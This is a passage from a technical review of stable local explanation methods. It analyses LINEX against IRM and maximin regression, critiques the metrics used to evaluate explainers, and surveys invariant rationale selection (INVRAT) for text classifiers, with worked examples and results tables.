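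An odd number of environments removes the protection against sign conflicts. If three environments have coefficients of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, LINEX returns 0.1, although the feature pushes the output down strongly in one of them. Adding a fourth environment with a coefficient of −0.1 changes the result to 0, while adding one with 0.3 leaves it at 0.1. Dhurandhar and colleagues defend the median as a stable choice that is also likely to be faithful, which is reasonable. But the claim that LINEX eliminates features whose coefficients differ in sign across environments is strictly true only for two environments.

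A rule that keeps the protection for any number of groups already existed in statistics. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) fits a single regression model to data from different periods or sources by choosing the coefficients that maximise the explained variance in the worst group. The solution is the weighted average of the groups' coefficients that is closest to zero, in a distance that depends on the inputs' covariance. For a single coefficient, this is 0 if any two groups' coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise the coefficient with the smallest absolute value. With two groups, this is exactly the LINEX rule. Adding a group either leaves the answer unchanged or shrinks it.

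| Coefficients in the environments | Plain average | LINEX | Maximin | One coefficient optimal in all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no |
| −0.3, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| −0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | no |

Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a result in which all coefficients are zero a warning sign that a standard regression may not be appropriate for the data. An explainer could likewise flag its zeros, which would give the user more information than a bare 0.

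### How much of IRM remains

The last column of the table applies IRM's condition to a single feature. A feature with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.9 fails because no single coefficient is best in both environments. LINEX reports 0.2. In the environment where the coefficient is 0.9, an explanation using 0.2 accounts for only about 40% of the variation that the feature could explain. A user who sees 0.2 can't tell whether the coefficient was 0.2 in both environments.

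The bound causes this leniency. Ahuja and colleagues recall an earlier result that the equilibria of the unbounded game, played on top of a shared representation, are exactly the invariant predictors. If the fits disagree, there is no equilibrium, so the unbounded game works as a test that something can fail. The bounded game always has an equilibrium and therefore always returns a number, which makes LINEX an estimator with a cautious bias. A test would require comparing the separate fits. LINEX makes that comparison easy but does not perform it.

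LINEX also differs from IRM in that it fits the model's outputs rather than true labels. It therefore gives full attribution to a spurious feature that the model uses consistently. For the pooled rule from Example 1, the fit in every local environment gives the same weights, and LINEX returns (0.29, 0.71). A faithful explainer should behave this way, but it means that a non-zero LINEX attribution is no evidence that a feature is core.

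LINEX also does not learn a representation, because, as Dhurandhar and colleagues explain, a person might not be able to interpret a learned summary of the inputs. As a result, LINEX can judge features only one by one. Suppose a credit model responds to the ratio of debt to income in the same way in every environment. IRM could in principle learn that ratio as an invariant summary, but LINEX has only separate coefficients for debt and income, which change from one environment to another even though the underlying rule does not.

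Replacing the model's outputs with true labels would not turn LINEX into IRM. Consider the bounded game on the data of Example 1, with the environments $s=1$ and $s=4$. In both, the error is lowest in the $X_1$ direction when the two weights add up to 1, so the environments disagree only about $X_2$, and its weight settles at the smaller of 0.5 and 0.8. The game ends at (0.5, 0.5), compared with (1, 0) for IRM. (Theorem 1 would have given (0.2, 0.5), but it doesn't apply, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated.)

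Ahuja and colleagues ran a similar case and got a result that looks much better:

| Method | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded game | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| ERM | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The label noise in their two environments had standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. If the effect is the label plus noise of variance 1, as the ERM weights suggest, then least squares in the low-noise environment alone gives about (0.96, 0.04). The game selects the fit with the smaller coefficient on the effect, which here was nearly correct. With noisier environments, as in Example 1, no such fit is available. Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general result for data with hidden common causes. If the spurious features are uncorrelated, the game comes closer to the ideal weights than ERM does, apart from exceptional mixtures of the environments. It reaches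 them exactly if the spurious coefficients have opposite signs in the two environments. They say the guarantee holds "despite not achieving perfect invariance".

### Two samples of one neighbourhood

IRM takes its environments as given, such as two hospitals. A single input comes with no environments, so LINEX has to create them. In the main experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues draw one base set of neighbours and take two bootstrap samples from it, picking points at random with replacement. LINEX therefore sends the model no more queries than LIME does, and the comparison is fair because both methods work from the same points.

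It also creates the main limit on what those experiments can show. The paper does not make this argument, but it needs only standard sampling theory. Fits to two bootstrap samples of one neighbourhood estimate the same coefficients. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so the fits differ only because the model is not exactly linear in the neighbourhood and the samples weight points differently. With $n$ points, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows, both fits approach the same coefficient, and so does the smaller of them. LINEX then filters out only sampling noise and returns what LIME would have returned on a large sample.

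For a sense of the sizes, suppose that the fit on the base set is 0.1, and that each bootstrap fit misses it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$:

| Points per sample | Typical error of each fit | Chance that LINEX reports 0 | Average LINEX coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 27% | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 2.5% | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically none | 0.094 |

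The default neighbourhoods in the experiments ranged from 10 points for the Iris flowers to 500 for a medical survey and for realistic perturbations of images. At 10 points the sign rule triggers often, but in this illustration chance triggers it in almost half of all runs. The model behaves the same way around the input in every row.

Filtering noise is still useful because queries to a commercial model can cost money, which may limit a user to a small $n$. For a feature whose fit on the base set is 0, the LINEX coefficient has a standard deviation 0.43 times that of a single bootstrap fit, compared with 0.71 times for the plain average of two such fits. LINEX is steadier because it pulls coefficients towards zero, and the last column of the table shows the bias this causes when the true value isn't zero. A larger sample would also make the coefficients more stable under resampling, without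 pulling them towards zero.

Bootstrap environments do not ensure that LINEX gives similar explanations at neighbouring inputs. For the rippled predictor, the narrow neighbourhood gave slopes of 7.1 and −5.1 at two nearby inputs. Two large bootstrap samples at the first input both give 7.1, and two at the second both give −5.1. Because the environments agree at each input, LINEX leaves both explanations unchanged. Two random halves of a dataset were useless as environments for IRM for the same reason.

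### Environments that do differ

The argument about bootstrap samples applies to the main experiments but not to the LINEX algorithm, which can use other kinds of environments. In the example with the abrupt climb, the environments have different widths, so their fits differ because of the shape of the function, and more data would not make them converge. Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest sampling extra points and clustering them into environments, and they list more varied strategies as future work.

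Different widths do help with the ripple. Give each input a narrow environment with standard deviation 0.01 and a wide one with 0.05, where the fitted slope is 1.00 at both inputs:

| Explanation | At $x_1=0$ | At $x_1=\pi/100$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow environment alone | 7.1 | −5.1 | 12.1 |
| Wide environment alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both pooled in equal numbers | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
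| LINEX | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

LINEX removes most of the instability of the narrow fit, but it is less stable here than a pooled fit, meaning an ordinary fit to the same points, because the signs conflict at one input and not at the other. Two nearly identical applicants would therefore get opposite answers about whether the feature matters. LINEX is guaranteed to move less than the worst of its fits, but not less than the pooled fit.

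The choice of environments also determines which reversals LINEX can detect. Suppose LINEX explains the model $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=0.5$. The best-fitting line over normally distributed neighbours has slope 1 whatever their standard deviation, so narrow and wide environments give the same slope and LINEX reports 1. Yet the model's slope changes sign at $x=0$, well inside a neighbourhood with standard deviation 1. Splitting that neighbourhood at $x=0.5$ would reveal the change, because lines fitted separately to each half, with their own intercepts, have slopes of −1.2 on the left and 3.2 on the right. However, the two halves have different centres, so the zero-mean condition fails and Theorem 1 no longer determines what LINEX returns.

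## What the LINEX experiments measured

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested LINEX on five datasets and published the results at NeurIPS in 2023. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary model and compared several explanations of it.

| Dataset | Contents | Model to explain | Points per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 flowers, four measurements each | Random forest, 93% accurate | 10 |
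| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS) | 11,136 records, 32 features | Random forest, $R^2$ of 0.325 | 500 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small grey images of clothing | Neural network, 87% accurate | 100 random or 500 realistic |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | Neural network, 95% accurate | 100 random or 500 realistic |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 10,662 sentences from film reviews | Naive Bayes, 75% accurate | 100 |

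The experiments used three kinds of neighbourhood. LIME generates random neighbours by adding noise to the input. MeLIME, a variant of LIME, draws realistic neighbours from a generator trained on the dataset, and MAPLE selects similar examples from the data. LINEX's two environments were bootstrap samples of the neighbourhood used by the method it was compared with. Smoothed LIME, which is unrelated to *S-LIME*, averages the LIME explanations from these two environments.

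Most scores are averages over five kernel widths, which set how quickly a neighbour's weight falls with distance. The standard errors also come from those five widths, not from repeated runs, so a significant lead is one that holds across widths but might not hold with a new random seed. MAPLE doesn't use the kernel width, so its five results are nearly identical and significance tests against it mean little.

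### Five metrics

The first metric, infidelity, measures the gap between model and explanation at the explained input. Generalised infidelity uses the explanations of neighbouring inputs instead:

$$\text{GI}=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_x|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{N}_x}\big|y_b(x)-y_e^{x'}(x)\big|.$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_x$ contains the three test examples nearest to $x$ for Iris, and the nearest five or ten for the other datasets. The term $y_e^{x'}(x)$ is the output at $x$ of the explanation fitted at $x'$.

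Coefficient inconsistency compares the explanations themselves. With $c^x$ for the vector of coefficients at $x$, it is

$$\text{CI}=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_x|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{N}_x}\big\|c^x-c^{x'}\big\|_1.$$

Unidirectionality, which Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced, looks only at signs. Given $m$ explanations of the same or nearby inputs, each with $d$ features, it is

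$$\Upsilon=\frac{1}{md}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{sgn}\big(w_j^{(i)}\big)\Big|,$$

where $w_j^{(i)}$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ in explanation $j$. It equals 1 if every feature keeps its sign throughout.

The last metric, class attribution consistency, is

$$\text{CAC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} r(\mu_e^y,\mu_y),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, $\mu_e^y$ the average explanation in class $y$, $\mu_y$ the average input in that class, and $r$ the correlation between the two.

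Coefficient inconsistency and unidirectionality measure neighbour stability, but they also reflect sampling noise because each explanation has its own random neighbourhood. Class attribution consistency measures none of the four kinds of stability, although the paper counts it as a stability metric.

### Where LINEX won and lost

LINEX did significantly better than its rivals in 21 of 40 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The comparisons are far from independent, since 15 of them use Iris, which has a test set of only 30 flowers. LINEX's clearest losses were all in fidelity. On the medical survey, for example, its infidelity was 0.098, compared with 0.063 for MAPLE.

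The results for Iris with random neighbourhoods show how much of the gain comes from simple averaging:

| Metric | LIME | Smoothed LIME | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Generalised infidelity (lower is better) | 0.132 | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| Coefficient inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Unidirectionality (higher is better) | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.802 |
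| Class attribution consistency (higher is better) | 0.667 | 0.878 | 0.921 |

Smoothed LIME alone achieves 64% of the total fall in coefficient inconsistency and 83% of the rise in class attribution consistency. LINEX cuts the remaining inconsistency by more than two thirds and contributes most of the gain in unidirectionality. The equilibrium rule therefore seems to improve on averaging alone, without reducing fidelity on this dataset.

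Another result from the supplement complicates this reading. With five environments, the theory predicts that LINEX returns the median of the five fits. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the median instead of the mean in smoothed LIME, with five fits on Iris, stability was about the same and infidelity was worse. Yet they report that LINEX kept its lead in stability as the number of environments changed. If LINEX were only taking medians, it should have lost that lead at five. The theorem's assumptions may fail here, because ten random points are too few to keep four features uncorrelated.

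The largest loss came on Fashion-MNIST, where LINEX and MeLIME used the same realistic neighbours:

| Metric | MeLIME | LINEX |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Generalised infidelity | 0.277 | 0.304 |
| Coefficient inconsistency | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Unidirectionality | 0.769 | 0.780 |
| Class attribution consistency | 0.327 | 0.649 |

The model's output is a probability, so LINEX's explanations are off by ten percentage points on average. Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that MeLIME overfits, which is plausible because an image has 784 pixels and a neighbourhood has only 500 points, so a linear fit has enough coefficients to match almost any outputs at those points. Infidelity at a single input can also be low for trivial reasons. SHAP's is zero here because its scores add up to the prediction by definition, but its generalised infidelity is 1.962, even though the probability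 it is supposed to match can't exceed 1. Generalised infidelity is the fairer comparison, and LINEX narrowly loses on that too.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also found that LINEX's infidelity was high on shirts and low on plain trousers. They argue that LINEX skips printed designs, which are not critical for recognising a shirt. That may be true, but if the network responds to the designs, an explanation of the network should include them.

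### How to score well without explaining better

The paper's formulas imply some weaknesses that it doesn't discuss. Halving all of an explainer's coefficients also halves its coefficient inconsistency. Suppose a feature gets 0.4 at one input and −0.2 at its neighbour, a gap of 0.6. After halving, the coefficients are 0.2 and −0.1 and the gap is 0.3, but the two explanations contradict each other as much as before. In the extreme case, all the coefficients are zero and a constant term equals the model's output at the input. This empty explanation gets perfect scores for infidelity and coefficient inconsistency, and only generalised infidelity and unidirectionality can detect the problem.

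LINEX shrinks coefficients because its rule selects the smaller of two fits. The supplement lists word scores for 27 film-review sentences, and in all 27 LINEX's largest score is below MeLIME's, typically by about a quarter. The lower-ranked words often score higher than under MeLIME, so LINEX also spreads its scores more evenly across words. In "enticing and often funny documentary", LINEX gives "funny" 0.377 and "and" 0.330.

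LINEX and MeLIME pick the same top word in 23 of the 27 listed sentences. The paper's main text shows three of the other four, and in each of these LINEX picks a more positive word than MeLIME, such as "masterpiece" where MeLIME picks "kind".

The published figures don't show how much of LINEX's lead in coefficient inconsistency is due to shrinkage. One remedy is to rescale explanations before comparing them. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) makes each set of importance scores sum to 1, then measures how far the scores move under small random changes to the input. Halving every coefficient has no effect on this measure. But the framework adds a tiny constant to every score to avoid dividing by zero, which turns an all-zero explanation into a uniform one. An explainer that always returned zeros would therefore get a perfect robustness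 score, and only the framework's separate fidelity score could reveal the problem.

*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) points out that stability metrics can penalise correct explanations, and this applies to coefficient inconsistency too. The paper proposes instead turning each explanation into a local model and checking whether the two models agree halfway between the inputs. The rippled predictor's gradients at 0 and $\pi/100$ have opposite signs, but the two tangent lines meet exactly halfway, where both predict 0.173, so this test would count the explanations as consistent. That is reasonable if the aim is to check whether two explanations describe the same function, but the two applicants would still receive opposite advice.

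*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes comparing inputs with similar outputs rather than just similar inputs. The rippled predictor's outputs at those two points are almost equal, so this test would presumably still count the pair as unstable.

Unidirectionality ignores the size of coefficients, so shrinking them can't raise it. Zeros lower it, since the sign of zero counts as 0, so LINEX's tendency to set coefficients to zero reduces its score. LINEX's lead on Iris, 0.802 against 0.704 for smoothed LIME, is therefore the best evidence of its better neighbour stability. However, random signs would average 0.5 with three explanations and 0.375 with four, so MAPLE's 0.458 on Iris is no better than chance. An explainer that gave every feature a positive score would also get a perfect 1.

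### Resemblance to the average input

Class attribution consistency has the most serious weakness. An explainer that ignores the model and returns the input itself gets a perfect score of 1, because its average explanation for each class equals the average input for that class.

An exact explanation can do much worse. Suppose there are two equally common classes, every feature has mean zero, and all explanations are for the same output, as in the Iris test. The class averages are then $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear model has the same coefficients $w$ at every input, so the correlations of $w$ with $\mu$ and $-\mu$ cancel, and the exact explanation scores 0.

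The score also depends on units. If someone records petal width in millimetres instead of centimetres, its average becomes ten times larger and its coefficient ten times smaller. This changes the correlation, although the model and the explanation are the same.

On Fashion-MNIST, a high score means that the average map looks like the average garment. This is a good sign only if maps that resemble their images are usually right about what the model uses, and *Feature salience* gives reason to doubt that they are. In that study, networks learned to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the watermark on half of each, and no watermark. The networks in the first condition used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer more common on dogs.

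All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, even for networks trained on images without it. In a comparison of the first two conditions, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in its importance, while whether it was informative explained only 2% to 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter. The study didn't test LIME or LINEX, but it shows that a map can depend heavily on the image and contain little information about what the model learned.

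### Erasing pixels and asking experts

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried to address the Fashion-MNIST result with an ablation test. They took the pixels with the largest coefficients, set them to the background value of −1, and ran the altered image through the network. Erasing LINEX's pixels changed the predicted probability much more than erasing MeLIME's did, and it changed the predicted class more often. The test is useful because it checks the explanation against the model. But background pixels already have the value −1, so erasing them does nothing. The test therefore favours an explanation that covers the garment over one that marks an empty gap, even if the network relies on the gap.

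The paper also reports the opposite result for six images near class boundaries. Erasing the 15% of pixels MeLIME ranked highest changed the class every time, while erasing LINEX's top 15% never did. In one case, erasing MeLIME's pixels opened up the area around a sneaker's heel, and the class changed to sandal.

Dhurandhar and colleagues call such cases rare and say that LINEX may ignore sensitive features near a decision boundary. That is a serious drawback for a method meant to give advice, because loan applicants who narrowly missed approval are the most able to act on that advice.

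The one practical trial used a large financial institution's fraud-detection model, which was about 91% accurate. The institution's experts thought that LINEX's attributions, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. LINEX usually gave the country perception index a negative coefficient, which fits the fact that a low index means high risk, while LIME often gave it a positive one.

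The paper gives no matching count for LIME and doesn't report whether the experts knew which method they were judging. The trial measured plausibility, which is agreement with what people expect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness to the model. If the model's risk score did rise with the index near some invoices, LIME's positive coefficient was correct there and pointed to a fault the bank would want to fix.

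*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of training models with constraints on their explanations, found the same gap. An invariance objective was among those that most improved the plausibility of explanations, but objectives of this kind improved fidelity only selectively.

### Must stability cost fidelity?

LINEX gained stability on Fashion-MNIST and lost fidelity, and there is some theory behind such a trade. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how SmoothGrad's maps depend on $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the random neighbours it averages over. Their bound on how much the map changes when one training example changes falls as a power of $1/\sigma$. Their bound on the distance between the smoothed and the original map grows with $\sigma$:

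$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}}\le\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of input features and $\Lambda$ depends on the network's weights. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that one property must suffer when the other improves, but the experiments on image datasets agreed with them. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging a misclassification needs fidelity most, while someone using a model to learn about the world needs stability.

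"Fidelity" here means closeness to the gradient at one point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a result by Yeh and colleagues that uses a broader definition of fidelity, namely the error in predicting how the output changes under a range of perturbations. Under certain conditions, smoothing makes an explanation less sensitive without increasing this error, and in practice it often reduces both sensitivity and error.

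The rippled predictor shows how the two results can both hold. At $x_1=0$, the smoothed slope is 1, far from the true slope of 11. But over the wide neighbourhood, with standard deviation 0.05, the line with slope 1 has a mean squared error of 0.005, about a fiftieth of the tangent's 0.255. Making the explanation more stable therefore reduces its fidelity at the point but can improve its fidelity over the neighbourhood.

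Some of LIME's instability can be removed without making its explanations less faithful to the model. *GLIME* (2023) changed how LIME samples its neighbours and got explanations that were both more stable and closer to the model, without any invariance rule. LIME was unstable when its kernel was narrow, and two of the five kernel widths in the LINEX experiments were a tenth or less of LIME's usual scale of $\sqrt d$. On Iris, LIME's coefficient inconsistency has a standard error of 0.132 across the five widths, so the choice of width mattered a great deal. A better sampler might have produced part of LINEX's improvement over LIME.

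*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. An explanation of a single model can be faithful and complete, but not stable under retraining. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied, which is the right result for the hospital that stores one measurement in two columns.

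### Benchmarks with known answers

None of the five metrics compares an explanation with a correct one, because nobody knows the correct one for a network trained on photographs. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) therefore built image datasets in which the informative pixels are known. Each of the 40,000 images in a dataset contains a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure, or both, on a noisy background. In the simplest version, the T marks one class and the L the other. In another, both figures appear, and the class depends on whether their brightness is the same or opposite. An ideal explanation gives importance only to pixels of the figures.

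Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, against four baselines that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random noise, and the image itself. The popular methods often did not do significantly better than noise or edge detection. The image itself, when used as the explanation, also gets a perfect class attribution consistency.

Many of the errors involve suppressors, which are features that have no relation to the label but help a model cancel noise in other features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example in which $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, so $x_2$ has a coefficient of −1 even though it carries no information about $s$ by itself.

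LINEX would return (1, −1), just as it returns the pooled rule's weights, and would score perfectly on infidelity, generalised infidelity, coefficient inconsistency and unidirectionality. The explanation misleads only a user who takes a large weight on $x_2$ to mean that $x_2$ is related to the outcome.

Gjølbye and colleagues designed a correction called PatternLocal for that user. It replaces each coefficient of a local linear explanation with the covariance between the feature and the explanation's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the example, this gives (1, 0).

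On the harder *XAI-TRIS* tasks, PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the other attribution methods, although edge filters matched or beat it on one task with a correlated background. PatternLocal can start from any local linear explanation, so someone could apply it to LINEX. LINEX seems to have no published results on a benchmark with known answers, with or without this correction.

### Since 2023

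No one seems to have independently replicated the LINEX results, and later comparisons of LIME variants tend to leave LINEX out. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, compares a new method with LIME and one other variant. It uses "stable" in yet another sense, to mean that a method's fidelity error varies little from one input to the next.

Some of the LINEX researchers have since approached the problem differently. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, observe that local explanation methods generally come without guarantees of stability. Their method takes an existing explanation of an input $x_0$ and searches for the largest box around $x_0$ in which that explanation remains faithful:

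$$\max\ w\quad\text{such that}\quad h\big(e_{x_0}(x),\,g(x)\big)\ge\theta\ \text{ for every } x \text{ within } w \text{ of } x_0 \text{ in each feature}.$$

Here $g$ is the model, $e_{x_0}$ is the explanation, $h$ measures fidelity and $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable value. The same explanation is used across the whole box, so it is stable there by construction, and the search tests whether it is also faithful. Near a sharp split in a decision tree, the box would shrink, so its size shows how far the explanation applies. This method doesn't use invariance, but it comes closer than LINEX to a sound test of stable explanations.

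The guarantee is probabilistic because the method can query the model only a limited number of times. Suppose the explanation's worst fidelity in a region falls short of $\theta$ by at least a margin $\epsilon$, and a fraction $F$ of the region comes within $\epsilon$ of that worst value. With $Q$ uniformly random queries, the chance of approving the region by mistake is at most $e^{-QF}$. For 1,000 queries and a failure that covers 1% of the region, this bound is about 0.005%. If the failure covers 0.01% of the region, the bound rises to about 90%, so the method can easily miss a narrow ridge or spike in the model.

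## Selecting rationales that predict equally well in every environment

LINEX explains an already trained model, whereas selective rationalisation builds the explanation into the model. One network, the generator, selects a part of the input called the rationale, usually a few words of a text, and a second network, the predictor, receives only the rationale. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) points out that this design guarantees that the selected features are the ones the predictor uses. The design also makes training difficult, because the generator learns which words matter from the predictor, which learns the task only from the words the generator selects.

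### Why the most predictive words may be the wrong ones

Most later methods extend RNP (rationalising neural predictions), a framework from 2016. RNP trains both networks for accuracy, which amounts to looking for the rationale with the most information about the label:

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{S}}\ I(Y;Z)\quad\text{such that}\quad Z=m\odot X.$$

Here $X$ is the text, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each word, and $\mathcal{S}$ limits how long and how scattered the rationale can be. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ measures how much the rationale $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$.

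*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of this objective with beer reviews. Suppose the label is the reviewer's score for smell. The sentence about smell predicts the score, but so does the sentence about palate, because beers that smell good tend to taste good. The overall verdict also predicts the score, because the verdict partly reflects the smell. A generator trained for accuracy may select any of the three.

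### The entropy condition

INVRAT, the method from Chang and colleagues, adds IRM's requirement to this objective. The selected words take the place of the representation $\Phi$, and the label must be independent of the environment $E$ once the rationale is known. In terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty, the condition is

$$H(Y\mid Z,E)=H(Y\mid Z).$$

In other words, someone who has read the rationale can't predict the label any better by learning where the review came from.

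INVRAT checks this with two predictors. Both receive the rationale, but only one also receives the environment. If $\mathcal{L}_i^*$ is the lowest loss that the environment-agnostic predictor can reach and $\mathcal{L}_e^*$ the lowest for the environment-aware one, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i^*+\lambda\,h(\mathcal{L}_i^*-\mathcal{L}_e^*),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function, such as one that returns positive gaps unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With enough data and flexible enough networks, the two losses equal $H(Y\mid Z)$ and $H(Y\mid Z,E)$, so the gap is zero exactly when the condition holds. The generator therefore cooperates with the first predictor and competes with the second.

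This test is stricter than IRMv1's. The environment-aware predictor can correct its output separately for each rationale, so it would expose the cancelling errors that IRMv1 missed in the two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues.

Suppose that every review contains one word about smell ("fragrant" or "musty") and one about palate ("smooth" or "harsh"), and that the generator may select only one of them. The data come equally from two breweries, and half of each brewery's reviews are positive about the smell. The smell word matches this label in 80% of reviews at both breweries, while the palate word matches it in 95% at the first and 75% at the second.

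| Rationale | Matches the label | $H(Y\mid Z)$, bits | $H(Y\mid Z,E)$, bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell word (core) | 80%, 80% | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Palate word (spurious) | 95%, 75% | 0.610 | 0.549 | 0.061 |

Without a penalty, the generator selects the palate word because it leaves less uncertainty. The environment-aware predictor does even better with that word because it can be more confident at the first brewery than at the second. If $h$ returns the gap itself, the generator switches to the smell word once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.8. If the palate word matched in 95% of reviews at the first brewery and 85% at the second, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 12, because the breweries would differ less and the word would predict better.

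Chang and colleagues prove that, in their causal model of the reviews, selecting the core passage also minimises the loss in the worst possible test environment. The proof assumes enough data, a flexible enough predictor and training that finds the global optimum. It also assumes that the relation between the core passage and the label never changes.

### What the first experiments found

In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues planted a spurious feature in IMDB film reviews. They split 25,000 training reviews into two environments and added a comma or a full stop to each review. The comma went with positive reviews and the full stop with negative ones in 90% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test data, the match fell to 10% and 30%.

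RNP included the planted mark in its rationale for 78% of the test reviews and reached 72% accuracy. INVRAT never included it and reached 87%. Chang and colleagues helped both methods by tuning them on validation data in which the punctuation was uninformative. A user without such data would find it harder to choose $\lambda$.

The second experiment used real correlations between scores for different aspects of a beer. To create environments, Chang and colleagues predicted each review's score for the target aspect from its scores for other aspects. The quarter of reviews with the smallest prediction errors supplied one environment, and the next quarter supplied the other. Each environment contributed 5,000 reviews with balanced labels. They then compared the rationales with human annotations of about 1,000 reviews, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's selected words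 that annotators also marked with the share of annotators' marked words that the model selected.

INVRAT had the highest F1 score in eight of nine combinations of aspect and rationale length. The largest gains were for appearance, where it scored 53 with 20-word rationales, against 12 for RNP and 14 for a method with an extra predictor that takes the unselected words as input. That method had slightly higher validation accuracy than INVRAT (82.6% against 81.3%), so accuracy alone would not have shown that it was using the wrong sentences. Crowd workers who saw only the rationale also guessed the aspect most accurately when the rationale came from INVRAT.

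### Later comparisons

Other researchers got less consistent results. *Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested INVRAT on beer reviews without balancing the labels. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) copied those INVRAT scores but reported much higher ones for RNP. The table gives F1 scores. Rationales are 20 words long in the first row and about 20% of the text in the others.

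| Study | Appearance: RNP, INVRAT | Aroma: RNP, INVRAT | Palate: RNP, INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 12, 53 | 34, 43 | 22, 48 |
| Yue and colleagues | 42, 63 | 44, 38 | 28, 34 |
| Liu and colleagues | 74, 63 | 68, 38 | 47, 34 |

The last row shows that the strength of the baseline can matter as much as the penalty. It doesn't show that plain RNP is better, because nobody reran INVRAT under the conditions that raised RNP's scores. In a comparison with BERT, a larger pretrained language model, INVRAT was ahead again, by 37 to 25 on appearance and by 33 to 32 on aroma. Yue and colleagues also tried both methods on Chinese criminal cases and found almost no difference. INVRAT predicted the charge correctly in 85.4% of cases and RNP in 85.1%, and annotators trained in law and computer science rated their rationales 3.57 and 3.49 out of 5 on average.

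Agreement with human annotations means more here than it did for LINEX, because the predictor actually depends on the highlighted words. It is less certain that such words help a model elsewhere. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that giving models information about rationales could improve classification in a new domain, but the gains varied between tasks and models.

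### Doing without environments

The main objection to INVRAT, made by Yue and colleagues, is that environments are hard to obtain. Liu and colleagues add that dividing the data requires knowledge of the spurious features. The beer experiment, for example, used the scores for the other aspects to form its environments. Liu and colleagues also argue that the penalty's weight is hard to set. If $\lambda$ is too small, the generator still selects spurious words over noise. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs the difference between noise and core words, since neither has a gap.

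One response is to examine the text left over after selection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, look for a rationale that leaves the unselected text as uninformative as possible about the label once the rationale is known. The 2024 study removes the rationale and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

$$\max_Z\ D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{-Z})\big),$$

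where $X_{-Z}$ is the text without the rationale. Removing a palate sentence should change nothing if the smell sentence is still there, so this criterion treats spurious words like noise. Its F1 scores at 20% of the text were 84, 74 and 54 for the three aspects, all above RNP's. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, also give up the search for the most informative part.

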